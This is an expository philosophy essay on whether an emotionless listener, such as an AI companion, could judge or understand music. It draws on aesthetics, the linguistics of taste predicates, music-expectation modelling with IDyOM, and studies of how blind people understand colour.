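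A square is a flat figure with four equal straight sides and four right angles, and a person who had never seen one could apply that definition. "Graceful" is harder to define this way. A critic might call a melody graceful because it is quiet, moves by small steps and curves gently down to its close. These are good reasons, but another melody might have all three features and be merely limp. If the critic added that the graceful melody has a light accompaniment, somebody could write a limp melody that had one too.

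Sibley concluded that aesthetic judgement requires aesthetic perception. This counts against a companion that works from a checklist, but not necessarily against one that learns from examples. If grace depends on a melody's other qualities, two performances that sound exactly alike in the same setting cannot differ in grace, so there is a pattern to learn even if nobody can write it down as a rule. Similarly, the programs that distinguished lullabies from dance songs did not need a definition of a lullaby.

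Sibley could reply that a program may sort melodies correctly without hearing the grace in any of them. This is a fair objection to the program, but a weaker one to a philosophical Vulcan, which does hear the melodies. A dance teacher can recognise grace in a style that bores her, so perceiving grace may not require enjoying it. But the teacher has enjoyed other dances, and philosophers disagree about whether someone who does not share the evaluation at all could apply a thick concept like "graceful" to new cases. Sibley's argument is about perception, so showing that affect is also necessary requires a further argument, such as Kant's.

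### Taking someone else's word for it

In 1980 the philosopher Richard Wollheim wrote that judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and that one person can pass them to another only within very narrow limits. This has become known as the acquaintance principle. Read literally, it is too strict, because someone can learn a lot about a painting from a good photograph. One later version requires only acquaintance with the particular aesthetic quality being judged, which a reproduction can provide. For a sonata, a recording would presumably be enough.

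The principle excludes a machine that has only read about the sonata. A philosophical Vulcan who has heard the sonata seems to satisfy the principle, unless "experience" is meant to include pleasure.

Philosophers have mostly argued about the second half of the principle, especially about pure testimony, where someone says that a work is beautiful and gives no reasons. Pessimists hold that nobody should form an aesthetic judgement on that basis, while optimists think it is sometimes fine.

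The pessimists can appeal to an example from Alison Hills. The editor of the film magazine *Sight and Sound* tells Evelyn that *Citizen Kane* is one of the greatest films of all time. It would be odd for her to form a confident opinion just because he said so, although she would surely believe him about its running time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such cases tend to seem just as odd when the story guarantees that the adviser is trustworthy, which suggests that the problem isn't just that critics are less reliable about greatness than about running times. Robert Hopkins therefore suggests that testimony may make aesthetic knowledge available while some other norm forbids people to use it.

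C. Thi Nguyen has perhaps the best explanation of why there would be such a norm. He thinks people engage with art mainly for the activity of forming judgements, and that getting them right matters less. Someone who adopts an expert's verdict skips that activity, much as a marathon runner who takes a taxi to the finish line skips the running.

Optimists point to cases in which hardly anyone hesitates to trust testimony about art. People believe that some lost works were beautiful. They also spend money and whole evenings on concerts that friends have recommended, which would be strange if a recommendation were almost no evidence of quality. Aaron Meskin, an optimist, attributes people's caution in other cases to the number of bad witnesses, since many people praise art out of snobbery or without knowing much about it. He accepts that testimony may never provide appreciation. If optimists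 concede this, they seem to have the better case about belief. Evelyn can reasonably believe that *Citizen Kane* is great, even if she lacks the appreciation that gives the belief most of its value.

Some of the optimists' examples may not be aesthetic judgements. Simon Blackburn observes that people sometimes use the words of an aesthetic judgement to report a consensus. Someone who says that Cleopatra was the most beautiful woman in the ancient world is probably describing her reputation, since he hasn't compared her with the millions of others.

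Even if the optimists are right, their arguments may not extend to an intelligence without emotions. Malcolm Budd argues that a person needs a general grasp of beauty to believe that a thing is beautiful, but doesn't need to have experienced that thing's particular beauty. In the same way, she can learn that a door she has never seen is green. But she has seen other green things, and people who believe a lost symphony was beautiful have enjoyed other symphonies. An intelligence without emotions would have to rely on testimony for much more than Evelyn does, namely the whole idea of aesthetic pleasure.

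Nguyen's pessimism, surprisingly, leaves more room for a philosophical Vulcan. The Vulcan can listen closely, compare performances and change its mind about how the parts of a movement fit together. If the activity is what matters, the Vulcan can take part fully, although it will not enjoy any of it.

### "It is delicious, but I have not tried it"

Linguists have found something like the acquaintance principle in everyday speech. If a guest says that the crème caramel is delicious, listeners assume that she has tasted it, whereas if she says that it contains cardamom, she may only have read the recipe. Ninan (2014), in *Taste Predicates and the Acquaintance Inference*, calls the assumption that she has tasted it the acquaintance inference, and finds it with "beautiful" as well as "tasty". "It is delicious, but I have not tried it" sounds wrong because the second half contradicts what the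 first half led the hearer to assume.

Speakers can usually cancel what they have merely suggested. "Jill has four cars" suggests that she has no more than four, but the speaker can add that she may have others. Calling a painting beautiful implies that the speaker has seen it, and adding "but I haven't seen it" sounds wrong. The implication also survives negation, since a guest who says that the crème caramel is not delicious still seems to have tried it. In this respect it resembles a presupposition, such as the assumption behind "John stopped smoking" that he used to smoke. But a speaker can reject that assumption by saying that John didn't stop smoking because he never started. A conference poster by Ninan (2014) gives a parallel sentence that fails: "The lobster rolls aren't tasty – I haven't even tried them yet!"

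A word or two is enough to remove the inference. A guest who has not touched the crème caramel can say "Apparently it is delicious", "It must be delicious" or "I believe it is delicious". She can also say that if it is delicious, her friend Bina will be pleased. Anand and Korotkova (2017), in *Acquaintance inferences and the grammar of directness*, call expressions that remove the inference "obviators". "Apparently" and "must" signal that the speaker is relying on indirect evidence, such as the empty plates around her, so hearers don't expect her to have tasted it.

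Several theories try to explain why the inference arises. *An Expressivist Theory of Taste Predicates* (Ninan, 2024) begins with the idea that people should assert only what they know, and that they normally cannot know whether something is delicious without tasting it. This explains the simple cases but not all the complex ones. Suppose a guest says, "Either the crème caramel is delicious or the panna cotta is, but I couldn't tell which was which." Hearers infer that she has tasted at least one of them. A principle about knowing that a particular dessert is delicious does not explain this, because she doesn't know which one is.

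On another theory, which Ninan attributes to Anand and Korotkova, "delicious" presupposes that the speaker's direct evidence settles whether the food is delicious, and words like "must" and "might" remove that presupposition. Ninan objects that, on this theory, a person who has not tasted the crème caramel could truly say that she believed it was delicious, and yet not believe what the sentence "The crème caramel is delicious" would express if she said it. He concludes that tasting affects whether she may assert the sentence, not whether the sentence is true.

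His own theory is that "It is delicious" expresses the speaker's liking for the taste, and nobody can like a taste without having tried it. He works the theory out for food but expects most of it to extend to other words, so sonatas can serve as an example. Suppose a listener has heard sonata A and liked it, has heard sonata B and not liked it, and has never heard sonata C. Her record contains a 1 for A, a 0 for B and a blank for C. There are two ways to complete it:

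| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First completion | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second completion | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With *n* blanks there would be 2ⁿ completions. She may assert a sentence if she believes it and it is true on every completion. "C is beautiful" is true only on the second completion and "C is not beautiful" only on the first, so she may assert neither. "Either C is beautiful or it isn't" is true on both, and people accept such sentences from speakers with no experience of the thing. "Exactly one of the three is beautiful" is true on the first but false on the second, so she has to hear C before she can say it. In ordinary speech, too, someone who says that exactly two things on a dessert table are delicious seems to have tasted everything on it.

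### What the companion could say about a sonata

A machine that has read about sonatas but never heard one cannot call a sonata beautiful or deny that it is, at least when "beautiful" expresses the speaker's own taste.

Ninan enters a 0 for anything the speaker has tried and not liked. A philosophical Vulcan never likes anything, so if it had heard all three sonatas, its record would be all zeros. On that record alone, it could declare that none of the sonatas is beautiful. That seems wrong. It would be like a woman with no sense of smell sniffing a rose and announcing that it has no scent. The belief requirement helps somewhat, because a Vulcan that trusts the critics will believe that sonata A is beautiful and so cannot sincerely deny it. But its record still prevents it from saying that A is beautiful. A sensible amendment would leave the record blank for any speaker that is incapable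 of liking, which puts the Vulcan in the same position as the machine. Ninan was describing human speech, where the problem hardly comes up.

When a person says "It must be beautiful" about a sonata she has not heard, she usually expects to like it. The Vulcan has no such expectation. If "beautiful" meant "pleasing to me", the sentence would be false whenever the Vulcan said it, with or without "must". Adding "must" therefore helps only if "beautiful" refers to a shared standard, such as the verdict of Hume's critics, or to someone else's taste.

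People often speak from somebody else's point of view. A friend who is asked how Sue's holiday in Sardinia is going might say that the seafood is delicious and that Sue loves the beaches. Listeners infer that Sue has eaten the seafood, but not that the friend has. Ninan calls this an exocentric use of "delicious", as opposed to an autocentric use, in which speakers go by their own taste.

Some sentences that contain no praise also require first-hand experience. A guest who says that the soup tastes as if it contains saffron needs to have tasted it, whether or not she enjoyed it. Similarly, a Vulcan who had heard a sonata could say what it sounds like, but a machine that had only read about it could not. The table applies these points to a sonata, with Ninan's rule amended for speakers that cannot like anything.

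| Sentence | Vulcan that has heard the sonata | Machine that has only read about it |
|---|---|---|
| "It is in B flat major." | Yes | Yes |
| "It sounds as if a bell is tolling in the bass." | Yes | No |
| "It is graceful." | Yes, if hearing grace does not require liking it | No |
| "It is beautiful", by the speaker's own taste | No | No |
| "It is not beautiful", by the speaker's own taste | No | No |
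| "Either it is beautiful or it isn't." | Yes | Yes |
| "It must be beautiful", by a shared standard | Yes | Yes |
| "Most listeners find it beautiful." | Yes | Yes |
| "She is enjoying herself. The hall is warm and the sonata is beautiful." | Yes, if she has heard it | Yes, if she has heard it |

This leaves the companion with a lot to talk about, since people leaving a concert also discuss how a piece is built, how the musicians played it and what the audience thought of it. But if the companion says without qualification that the music is beautiful, a listener who doesn't know what it is will assume it enjoyed the music. Someone whose poem a chatbot calls beautiful may likewise assume the chatbot enjoyed it.

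The assumption depends on what hearers know about the speaker. If everyone knew that the companion felt nothing, they would probably take its "beautiful" as a judgment based on other people's experience, as they would in a guidebook compiled from other guidebooks. If the woman knew this about the companion, it could agree with her that the Schubert was heartbreaking without misleading her.

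## Can music be understood without being moved by it?

Even if the companion doesn't mislead anyone, the woman may suspect that it hasn't understood the music. Whether she is right depends on what understanding a piece requires beyond hearing it.

A dog can hear the quintet, and the violent middle section may frighten it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Music*, people also hear how the tones relate to one another, and they hear a melody leap up, wander off and come to rest. Some of this is purely intellectual. In Erkki Huovinen's example, a tune in C major returns in D flat major, but in a lower octave. One listener hears it come back higher, because D flat lies just above C, while another hears it come back lower, because all its notes are lower. Huovinen argues that a listener really understands the change only if she sees that the tune has moved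 down a major seventh, which is why both are right.

Philosophers also argue about how much of a piece a listener has to hold in mind. Peter Kivy thinks that understanding most Western classical works requires following their large-scale form, and by that standard an intelligence without emotions could do better than most human listeners. Jerrold Levinson thinks it is usually enough to follow each passage and its connection to the next, but he counts emotional qualities among the things to follow. Many philosophers agree with him that understanding a sad piece requires noticing its sadness. They disagree about where the sadness is, and therefore about whether a mind that cannot be sad could find it. They mostly discuss instrumental music, because it is easy to see why a song with sad words is sad.

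### Beauty in the notes

The Viennese critic Eduard Hanslick made the classic case for leaving sadness out of an account of music. In *On the Musically Beautiful* (1854), he wrote that the content of music consists entirely of "sonically moved forms".

Hanslick rejected the idea that the purpose of music is to arouse feelings. He argued that feelings depend on a listener's experience and training, so they vary too much to serve as a standard. He thought a poor piece could move a whole audience to tears while a beautiful one left some listeners unmoved. Unlike Kant and Hume, he also thought that a beautiful thing stays beautiful when nobody is paying attention to it.

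Hanslick also rejected the idea that music is about emotions. He thought that emotions contain thoughts. Hope, for example, involves the idea of a better future, which notes without words cannot convey. Music can speed up, slow down, swell and fade, but many different emotions do the same, so these changes don't identify a particular emotion.

The philosopher Nick Zangwill defends a more radical version, on which music in itself has nothing to do with emotion. He thinks the value of music is in the sounds, and that a listener can appreciate it without any emotion. On his view, when the woman calls the slow movement heartbreaking, she is using a metaphor for a kind of beauty. Guczalski, in *Emotions in Music*, objects that Zangwill hardly argues for this thesis, and that Hanslick himself regarded emotional content as fairly important.

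A bigger problem is that the metaphor is hard to put into literal terms. If someone replaced "heartbreaking" with "slow, quiet and almost motionless", the woman would probably say that the new description left out what she admired. Formalists also have to explain why the Mafa, who had never heard Western music, could match it to happy, sad and frightened faces. They could say that the Mafa were only matching lively sounds to lively faces, but then the link between music and emotional behaviour is more than a figure of speech.

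Hanslick and Zangwill both keep a place for pleasure, even though formalism seems to be the ideal theory for a listener without affect. Hanslick thought that beauty exists for the pleasure of whoever contemplates it, although the pleasure isn't what makes the thing beautiful. Zangwill says that hearing musical beauty gives us pleasure when we are fortunate, and that we can't begin to understand why people value music unless we put beauty and the experience of it first. A listener who felt pleasure but no emotions would therefore miss nothing that matters to a formalist. A philosophical Vulcan, who feels neither, could hear how the quintet is made, and perhaps that it is beautiful, but would get no pleasure from it and might not understand why people value hearing it.

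### Sadness that nobody feels

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytic Perspectives in the Philosophy of Music* distinguishes expressing an emotion, which requires having it, from being expressive of one, which requires only the appearance. A Saint Bernard, for example, looks sad even when it is happy. The article also describes a lonely man in the corner at a party who can hear that the song is cheerful, though it may only make him more frustrated.

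Kivy and Stephen Davies independently built theories of music on this distinction. For Kivy, sad music resembles the way sad people speak and move. It is slow and tends to sink, while happy music is sprightly and often leaps. Davies puts more weight on posture and gait. He thinks music is sad in the sense that a weeping willow is, and that this is a literal, secondary meaning of the word, like the "arms" of a chair. On either theory, the melody in the quintet could be sad because it hardly moves, like a person too stricken to get up, even if Schubert, the players and the audience never felt that way.

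Minor chords are hard for Kivy to explain because they don't resemble anything that sad people do. He attributed their sadness to convention, but it is hard to see how the convention could have started if the chords had sounded neutral at first. The companion could easily learn from books the convention that minor means sad, much as Western children have to learn that major means happy.

Levinson objects more generally that everything resembles everything else in some way. A funeral march has something in common with an expression of joy, and a cup of coffee has something in common with sadness. Davies replies that a resemblance counts only if it leads competent listeners to experience the music as resembling the emotion. On this view, the sadness of a piece depends on what listeners hear in it, not on whether it saddens them.

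The reply makes the task harder for a machine. If sadness were only a matter of shape, the machine could compare the melody with recordings of people walking and talking, and measure the match. On Davies's view, it also has to find out which resemblances strike human listeners, and it can't settle that by its own measurements. Like the machine that applies Hume's standard, it could be right about the judges' verdict without being one of the judges. Some humans may not count as judges either, since Levinson would exclude listeners who deny that music is expressive at all.

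A philosophical Vulcan might hear the resemblance, since it can watch and listen to people who are grieving. Kivy thought it would not understand the music any better if it also became sad. Like Hanslick, he believed that an emotion needs an object and a belief about that object, and a string quintet gives the listener no sad event to believe in. If the woman becomes sad, the cause must be some private association, such as a funeral where she once heard the piece. Another listener will have different associations, so neither learns anything about the music from them. Kivy accepted only one emotion as relevant. It has no name, its object is the music, and it depends on the belief that the music is beautiful or well made, which the Vulcan could believe even though it could not feel the emotion.

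Davies disagrees. A person can be anxious about nothing in particular, and someone who spends a day among moping people may catch their mood without being sad about anything. He thinks listeners can catch sadness from music in the same way, and that this sadness is "an element of" understanding the piece, not just a side effect of it.

This is harder to defend than the rest of Davies's theory. Suppose two listeners pick out the same bar as the saddest and agree on why a faster performance would ruin it, but only one of them is moved. It isn't obvious what the unmoved listener has failed to understand. Davies may not need to claim that she has failed, because he describes an emotional reaction as one way people listen with understanding, which leaves room for others.

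### When the feeling comes first

The simplest form of the arousal theory makes feeling essential by defining sad music as music that makes listeners sad, but it is easy to refute. The man at the party hears the cheerfulness without feeling cheerful himself, and many competent listeners say that music doesn't move them. If music's expressiveness were only its power to cause feelings, a drug that caused the same feelings would be as valuable as the music.

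In Derek Matravers's more careful version, sad music normally arouses the kind of feeling that would be an appropriate reaction to a sad person, such as pity or sadness. Justine Kingsbury asks what would then be inappropriate about a listener who feels nothing. Someone who is unmoved by a friend's misery lets the friend down, but a piece of music can't be let down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main difficulty is that a listener must notice the sadness before she can react to it with pity, so the sadness can't consist in her reaction.

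Jenefer Robinson, who draws on psychological research, thinks feeling often comes before understanding. Music can produce the bodily changes typical of a mood before listeners realise what the music expresses. They may then find something for the mood to be about. For example, a happy piece puts somebody in a cheerful mood, which turns into happiness when she notices something on her desk that reminds her of a friend she will soon see. Davies objects that she is now happy about the friend and not responding to the music at all.

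Even so, if Robinson is right about the order, people find out what a piece expresses partly by noticing how it affects them. A Vulcan could not do that, but there might be other ways to find out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers increasingly agree that these lower-level reactions play some role, though probably as a cause of the emotional qualities people hear and not as part of what expressiveness is. If so, something else could cause a listener to recognize those qualities. The programs that identified lullabies and dance songs did so without reacting to the music. That was a coarse task, however, and a program that can identify a lullaby might still be unable to tell what a late Schubert piece expresses.

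Robinson also claims that highly expressive works let an audience feel what it is like to be in the state they express. Nothing can substitute for that feeling, so if knowing what grief is like is part of understanding the quintet, a listener without emotions cannot fully understand it.

Levinson's own theory relies mainly on imagination. He thinks people call a passage sad when they can readily hear it as somebody's expression of sadness, which requires them to imagine a person in the music, whom philosophers call a persona. Critics reply that many competent listeners notice no such person. Levinson answers that the imagining may be unconscious, which makes his claim difficult to test. The critics also point out that the music doesn't determine whether the violent section of the slow movement is the first character breaking down or a second one arriving. Levinson replies that a theory of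 basic expressiveness doesn't have to say how many characters there are.

A Vulcan could make up either story. If listeners need only imagine that someone is grieving, the persona theory gives the Vulcan as good a chance of understanding the music as anyone else. If they must imagine the grief from the inside, the Vulcan would be less likely to understand it. Levinson thinks that sad music gives listeners the feeling of sadness without the loss that normally goes with it, so that they can savour it and become "cognoscenti of feeling". The Vulcan has no such feeling to savour, and perhaps neither do people who perceive music normally but take no pleasure in it. But Levinson's point explains why people seek out sad music, and a listener who cannot share that reward could still be right about which pieces are sad.

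### What comes next

The American music theorist Leonard Meyer started instead from the sense that music is going somewhere. In *Emotion and Meaning in Music* (1956), he argued that a passage has meaning for listeners because it leads them to expect a continuation, which the composer can then delay or deny. He thought the delay could produce either feeling or thought. One listener feels the tension, while another, perhaps with more training, considers what the composer is doing, and both are following the same musical process. Of all these theories, Meyer's probably offers the most to a mind without emotions, since such a mind can understand the music's meaning as long as it has the right expectations.

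Meyer soon connected his idea with information theory, which can be used to measure expectations. An event with probability *p* has a surprisal of −log₂ *p* bits. A probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits, and each further halving adds another bit. Entropy is the average surprisal of everything that could happen next, weighted by probability. It measures how uncertain a listener is before the event, while surprisal measures how unexpected the event turns out to be.

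Suppose a piece in C major has reached a G major chord. This is the dominant, the chord that most strongly suggests a return to the home chord of C major, or tonic. The composer could write a deceptive resolution instead, by moving to A minor. That chord shares two of its three notes with C major but doesn't sound like an ending. The probabilities here are invented:

| Next chord | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Probability × surprisal |
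|---|---|---|---|
| C major (tonic) | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| G major again | 0.15 | 2.74 | 0.41 |
| F major | 0.10 | 3.32 | 0.33 |
| A minor (deceptive) | 0.05 | 4.32 | 0.22 |

The tonic carries about 0.5 bits of information and the deceptive resolution about 4.3. The last column sums to an entropy of about 1.3 bits, which is fairly low because the listener is confident that C major is coming.

Suppose instead that the music has been drifting between keys. One chord has a probability of 0.4, and twelve others have 0.05 each, so the entropy is about 3.1 bits. If A minor is one of the twelve, its surprisal is still 4.3 bits, but it no longer contradicts a confident expectation, so surprisal alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. If the most likely chord arrives, its surprisal is only 1.3 bits, which doesn't show that the listener guessed right when guessing was hard.

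The best-known program for estimating such probabilities is IDyOM ("information dynamics of music"). Pearce (2018), who designed it, describes its two parts in *Statistical learning and probabilistic prediction in music cognition*. One learns from a large collection of music, which stands in for a lifetime of listening. The other starts empty with each new piece and learns the patterns that the piece repeats. To predict the next note, the program uses what followed similar sequences in the past. Longer sequences allow more specific predictions but may have occurred only once or twice, so IDyOM blends their predictions with those from shorter, more common sequences.

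Pearce tried IDyOM on a theme from Schubert's Octet that Meyer had analysed by hand. Meyer wrote that G was the probable next note at one point, but Schubert wrote an A, which Meyer found poignant. After training on 903 folk songs and chorales, IDyOM gave the G a probability of 0.186 and the A only 0.013, which correspond to 2.4 and 6.3 bits of information content. Pearce treats this as agreement with Meyer, but the agreement is only partial, because IDyOM gave D the highest probability, 0.344, and rated E slightly more probable than G. After the A, the probability of a G rises to 0.535, and a G does come next. This fits Meyer's explanation that the A creates a gap that the melody then tends to fill by descending.

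A program can therefore recover part of an expert's account of a poignant moment just by counting notes. People also don't seem to be born with these expectations about melody. According to *Human newborns form musical predictions based on rhythmic but not melodic structure*, a study that used IDyOM, newborns predict rhythms but not melodies. If people learn these expectations by hearing music, a machine can learn them too.

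IDyOM works from notes, not sound, and it cannot handle five instruments playing at once. Newer programs work directly from recordings. *Estimating Musical Surprisal from Audio in Autoregressive Diffusion Model Noise Spaces* (2025) cites one whose surprisal values helped to predict the electrical activity of listeners' brains as they heard singing. In *MEX* (2026), Bjare, Kim and colleagues present a standard set of tests and say it isn't yet clear that neural networks beat IDyOM on melodies. The tests check whether a program's surprisal falls when music repeats, whether it peaks where a new section begins, whether it matches IDyOM's, and whether it predicts brain activity, but not whether listeners enjoyed the music.

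### Pop songs without the tunes

For *Uncertainty and surprise jointly predict musical pleasure*, Cheung, Harrison and colleagues (2019) trained IDyOM on about 80,000 chords from 745 American hit songs from 1958 to 1991. They then took 30 chord progressions from these songs, removed the words and melodies, transposed them all to C major, and played each chord for 2.4 seconds on synthesised marimba and guitars over a simple beat. As they listened, 39 adults moved a slider to show how pleasant they found each chord. Nobody could name any of the songs, so memories of the originals are unlikely to explain the ratings.

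The listeners gave high ratings to surprising chords when they should have been confident about what was coming, as with the A minor after the dominant, and to unsurprising chords when almost anything could have come next. Brain scans showed the same combined effect of uncertainty and surprise in the amygdala, hippocampus and auditory cortex. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, which many researchers regard as central to musical pleasure, reflected only uncertainty.

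*Cognitive and sensory expectations independently shape musical expectancy and pleasure* (Cheung, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) later reanalysed the ratings. Its results suggest that listeners liked surprise less than the original summary implies. Where uncertainty was average, a chord whose surprisal was one standard deviation higher scored about 0.32 standard deviations lower for pleasantness. The interaction between surprisal and uncertainty was −0.12, so where uncertainty was one standard deviation below average, the drop was only about 0.20. On these averages, surprise usually made chords less pleasant, and would begin to raise the ratings only when uncertainty was about 2.7 standard deviations below average, meaning that listeners were very sure what would come next.

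The reanalysis also included a model of the ear and short-term memory, which measures how much a chord's sound differs from the sounds just before it. Chords that differed more were slightly more pleasant, the opposite of the result for IDyOM's surprisal. In a separate experiment, 13 musicians and 12 non-musicians rated how surprising the chords were. IDyOM matched the musicians' ratings more closely, so its probabilities describe some listeners better than others. The pleasantness scores were also averages over the whole group. Cheung may be right to suggest, in the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' *The Science of a Billboard Hit Song* (2019), that algorithms could use a song's structure to predict how well it will do, but that prediction wouldn't show whether the woman will like it.

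Other experiments support the basic pattern but complicate it. In *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies*, 24 people rated 50 excerpts of real melodies while in a brain scanner. They also preferred surprises in predictable music and confirmation in unpredictable music. This time the researchers did find the combined effect in the striatum, the region that includes the nucleus accumbens. *Surprise-related activation in the nucleus accumbens interacts with music-induced pleasantness* used three complete pieces, in which surprising moments raised listeners' arousal but made the music more pleasant at some points and less pleasant at others.

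A chord's effect also depends on the wider context. *Bodily maps of uncertainty and surprise in musical chord progression* compares predictable chords that followed another predictable chord with predictable chords that followed a surprising one. Listeners felt the first kind partly in the abdomen and rated it as more positive, although a measure based only on the previous chord would treat the two alike. Cheung's version of IDyOM could take earlier chords into account, but it could not represent the large-scale structure that Kivy thinks listeners need to grasp. Some music also depends very little on expectation. *Understanding Design Features of Music and Language* gives the example of *musique concrète*, which composers assemble from recorded sounds.

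### Expecting a chord and wanting it

Hansen, Dietz and Vuust (2017) point out in *Predictions and the brain* that predicting the next chord is different from predicting how much one will like it. Both kinds of prediction can be wrong by a little or a lot, but a mistake about liking can also be good or bad, because the chord may be better or worse than expected. IDyOM makes only the first kind of prediction. In Cheung's experiment, 39 people used sliders to rate how much they liked the chords, and the researchers then found a formula relating those ratings to IDyOM's output. If the same people had hated every deceptive resolution, the formula would have changed, but IDyOM's probabilities would have stayed the same.

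Surprisal also doesn't distinguish a poignant note from a wrong one, since a violinist's slip may be just as improbable as Schubert's A. The companion could still explain part of the difference by pointing out that the A prepares the G that follows, while a slip usually leads nowhere. If it can do this with unfamiliar pieces too, it is making inferences as well as predictions.

Some neuroscientists would say that we don't need a separate notion of value, because the brain is constantly trying to reduce its prediction errors and reward is just success in doing so. Hansen and colleagues are sympathetic to this view, and a related theory holds that beauty lies in progress at compressing information. If they are right, a good enough predictor might have everything that makes up musical pleasure. But IDyOM also gets better at predicting a piece as it proceeds, and hardly anyone would say that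 it enjoys the Octet. Defenders of the theory could reply that a brain has something IDyOM lacks, such as a body to look after, but they would then need to explain why this addition isn't just a form of affect.

When the dominant sounds, the woman both expects the tonic and wants it, and she enjoys the slight discomfort of waiting. A weather forecaster can give a 70 per cent chance of rain without wanting it to rain, and IDyOM likewise predicts the tonic without wanting it. If A minor comes instead of C major, the program records an information content of 4.3 bits and moves on to the next chord, with no unresolved tension.

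An engineer could give a program the goal of reaching the tonic, and a philosophical Vulcan might want the tonic because it judges the phrase incomplete. Either would want the resolution only in the thin sense that a chess program wants checkmate. Wanting and liking seem to be partly separate in music, too. *Atonal Music* describes research linking anticipation of an intense musical moment to activity in one part of the striatum, the caudate nucleus, and the moment itself to activity in another, the nucleus accumbens. But the Vulcan would not feel discomfort during the delay or relief when the tonic arrived.

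The woman's response to pieces she knows by heart suggests that her wanting is more than a strong expectation she happens to feel. Hansen and colleagues distinguish expectations about a style from expectations about a particular piece, and the two can conflict. A deceptive resolution may still violate her sense of how such phrases usually end, even when she remembers that this one ends on A minor. A companion with a perfect memory could keep both sets of probabilities and explain to her why the chord still sounds surprising. But that conflict can't explain why, on her fiftieth hearing, she is still impatient for a tonic that is normal for the style and whose arrival she can predict to the second.

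## What can people know about an experience they have never had?

Nobody has found a philosophical Vulcan to test, so the closest cases available are people who lack one kind of experience that most others have. Some have never seen colour, and some hear music normally but get no pleasure from it. They all have feelings, which is an important difference from the companion at the concert, but they show how much a person can learn about an experience from those who have it.

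One old answer is that they can learn only shallow facts. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), the neuroscientist Marina Bedny traces this view to John Locke. On this view, a person born blind can learn that marigolds are yellow and tomatoes are red without understanding colour. Likewise, the companion could memorise that the slow movement is heartbreaking but do little with that fact.

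### The colour of a banana

Bedny's group tested the idea on 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments, which Barratt (2021) describes in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*. In the first, participants named a common colour for each of 54 kinds of object and judged whether two objects of the same kind were likely to be the same colour. Some objects were natural, such as strawberries. Others were artificial, including some whose colour serves a function, such as stop signs, and some whose colour does not, such as book covers.

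Half of the blind participants said that bananas were yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to share a colour, and thought this less likely for two books. This is almost the reverse of what Locke's view predicts, because the blind participants were missing some of the simple facts he thought they could pick up but had the general understanding he thought they would lack.

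In the second experiment, participants imagined discovering an unknown civilisation on a remote island. The islanders used green gems called Enlies for power and yellow devices called Kanpas to spray odourless chemicals around the home. Participants then guessed how likely the next Enly or Kanpa was to be the same colour as the first. The blind and sighted groups again reasoned alike. Nobody could have told the blind participants the answers beforehand, because the objects don't exist. Their answers were therefore inference, in the sense used for the companion, and are better evidence of understanding than anything they said about bananas.

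In the third experiment, both groups explained why things have the colours they do. For natural objects, about a third of each group said that they just are that way, and about as many described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For stop signs and similar objects, about half of each group mentioned convention, and a quarter said that the colour made the object easier to see. The groups differed more on objects like books, where one group appealed to somebody's aesthetic choice 64 per cent of the time and the other 44 per cent.

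A blind person can reason well about an object's colour and still get it wrong. Rosen's Johns Hopkins University press release, *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, gives the example of polar bears, which someone might reasonably expect to be black because black absorbs heat.

A later experiment from the same laboratory shows how this reasoning might work. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various manufactured things were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and mild painkillers. In each pair, having many colours would help the first object serve its purpose but not the second.

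Both groups gave the first kind more colours, by about the same amount, but their stated reasons differed. One sighted participant remembered the fairy tale books they owned, saying, "The ones we own are colorful." A blind participant worked out what a publisher would want, saying that the books are for children and that "colors grab a kid's attention".

Reasoning is a good but imperfect substitute for looking. On average, a sighted person's estimates correlated at 0.72 with the average estimates of a separate sighted group, and a blind person's at 0.59. For differences within pairs, such as how many more colours the fairy tale book had than the manual, the average estimates of two sighted groups correlated at 0.86, and those of the blind and sighted groups at 0.51.

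### What looking adds

In an earlier study that Kim also worked on, 20 blind and 20 sighted adults ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The news site Inverse reported that the groups disagreed most about colour, although colour is easier to describe than shape. This suggests that blind people don't learn about appearances mainly from being told about them, because they would then do best on whatever is easiest to describe. People rarely bother to say that a polar bear is white, and knowing how the animal lives isn't enough to work out its colour.

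Other gaps are small but strange. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (Speed, Poort and colleagues, 2025) reports that blind and sighted participants both knew that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. In an older experiment on fruit and vegetables, which the paper also describes, most of the blind participants could name the colours accurately, but they didn't use colour when sorting the items into groups. So a person may know a fact but seldom think of using it. A music lover might notice something similar if the companion could always say which passage was heartbreaking when asked, but never brought it up.

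Speed and colleagues asked 17 people who had lost their sight early in life and 17 sighted people to rate 100 Dutch nouns from 0 to 5 for how much people experience each thing through sight, hearing, touch and other senses. The average rating for sight was 4.09 in the blind group and 4.36 in the sighted group, a difference that could be due to chance. The blind group gave higher ratings for touch, 3.35 against 2.74, so their own experience affected their answers.

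Earlier studies of this kind asked how much "you" experience a thing by seeing it. Speed and colleagues changed "you" to "people" because they assumed that blind participants would otherwise answer 0 every time. Their results therefore show that blind people know how large a part sight plays in other people's lives, but not whether they know what seeing is like.

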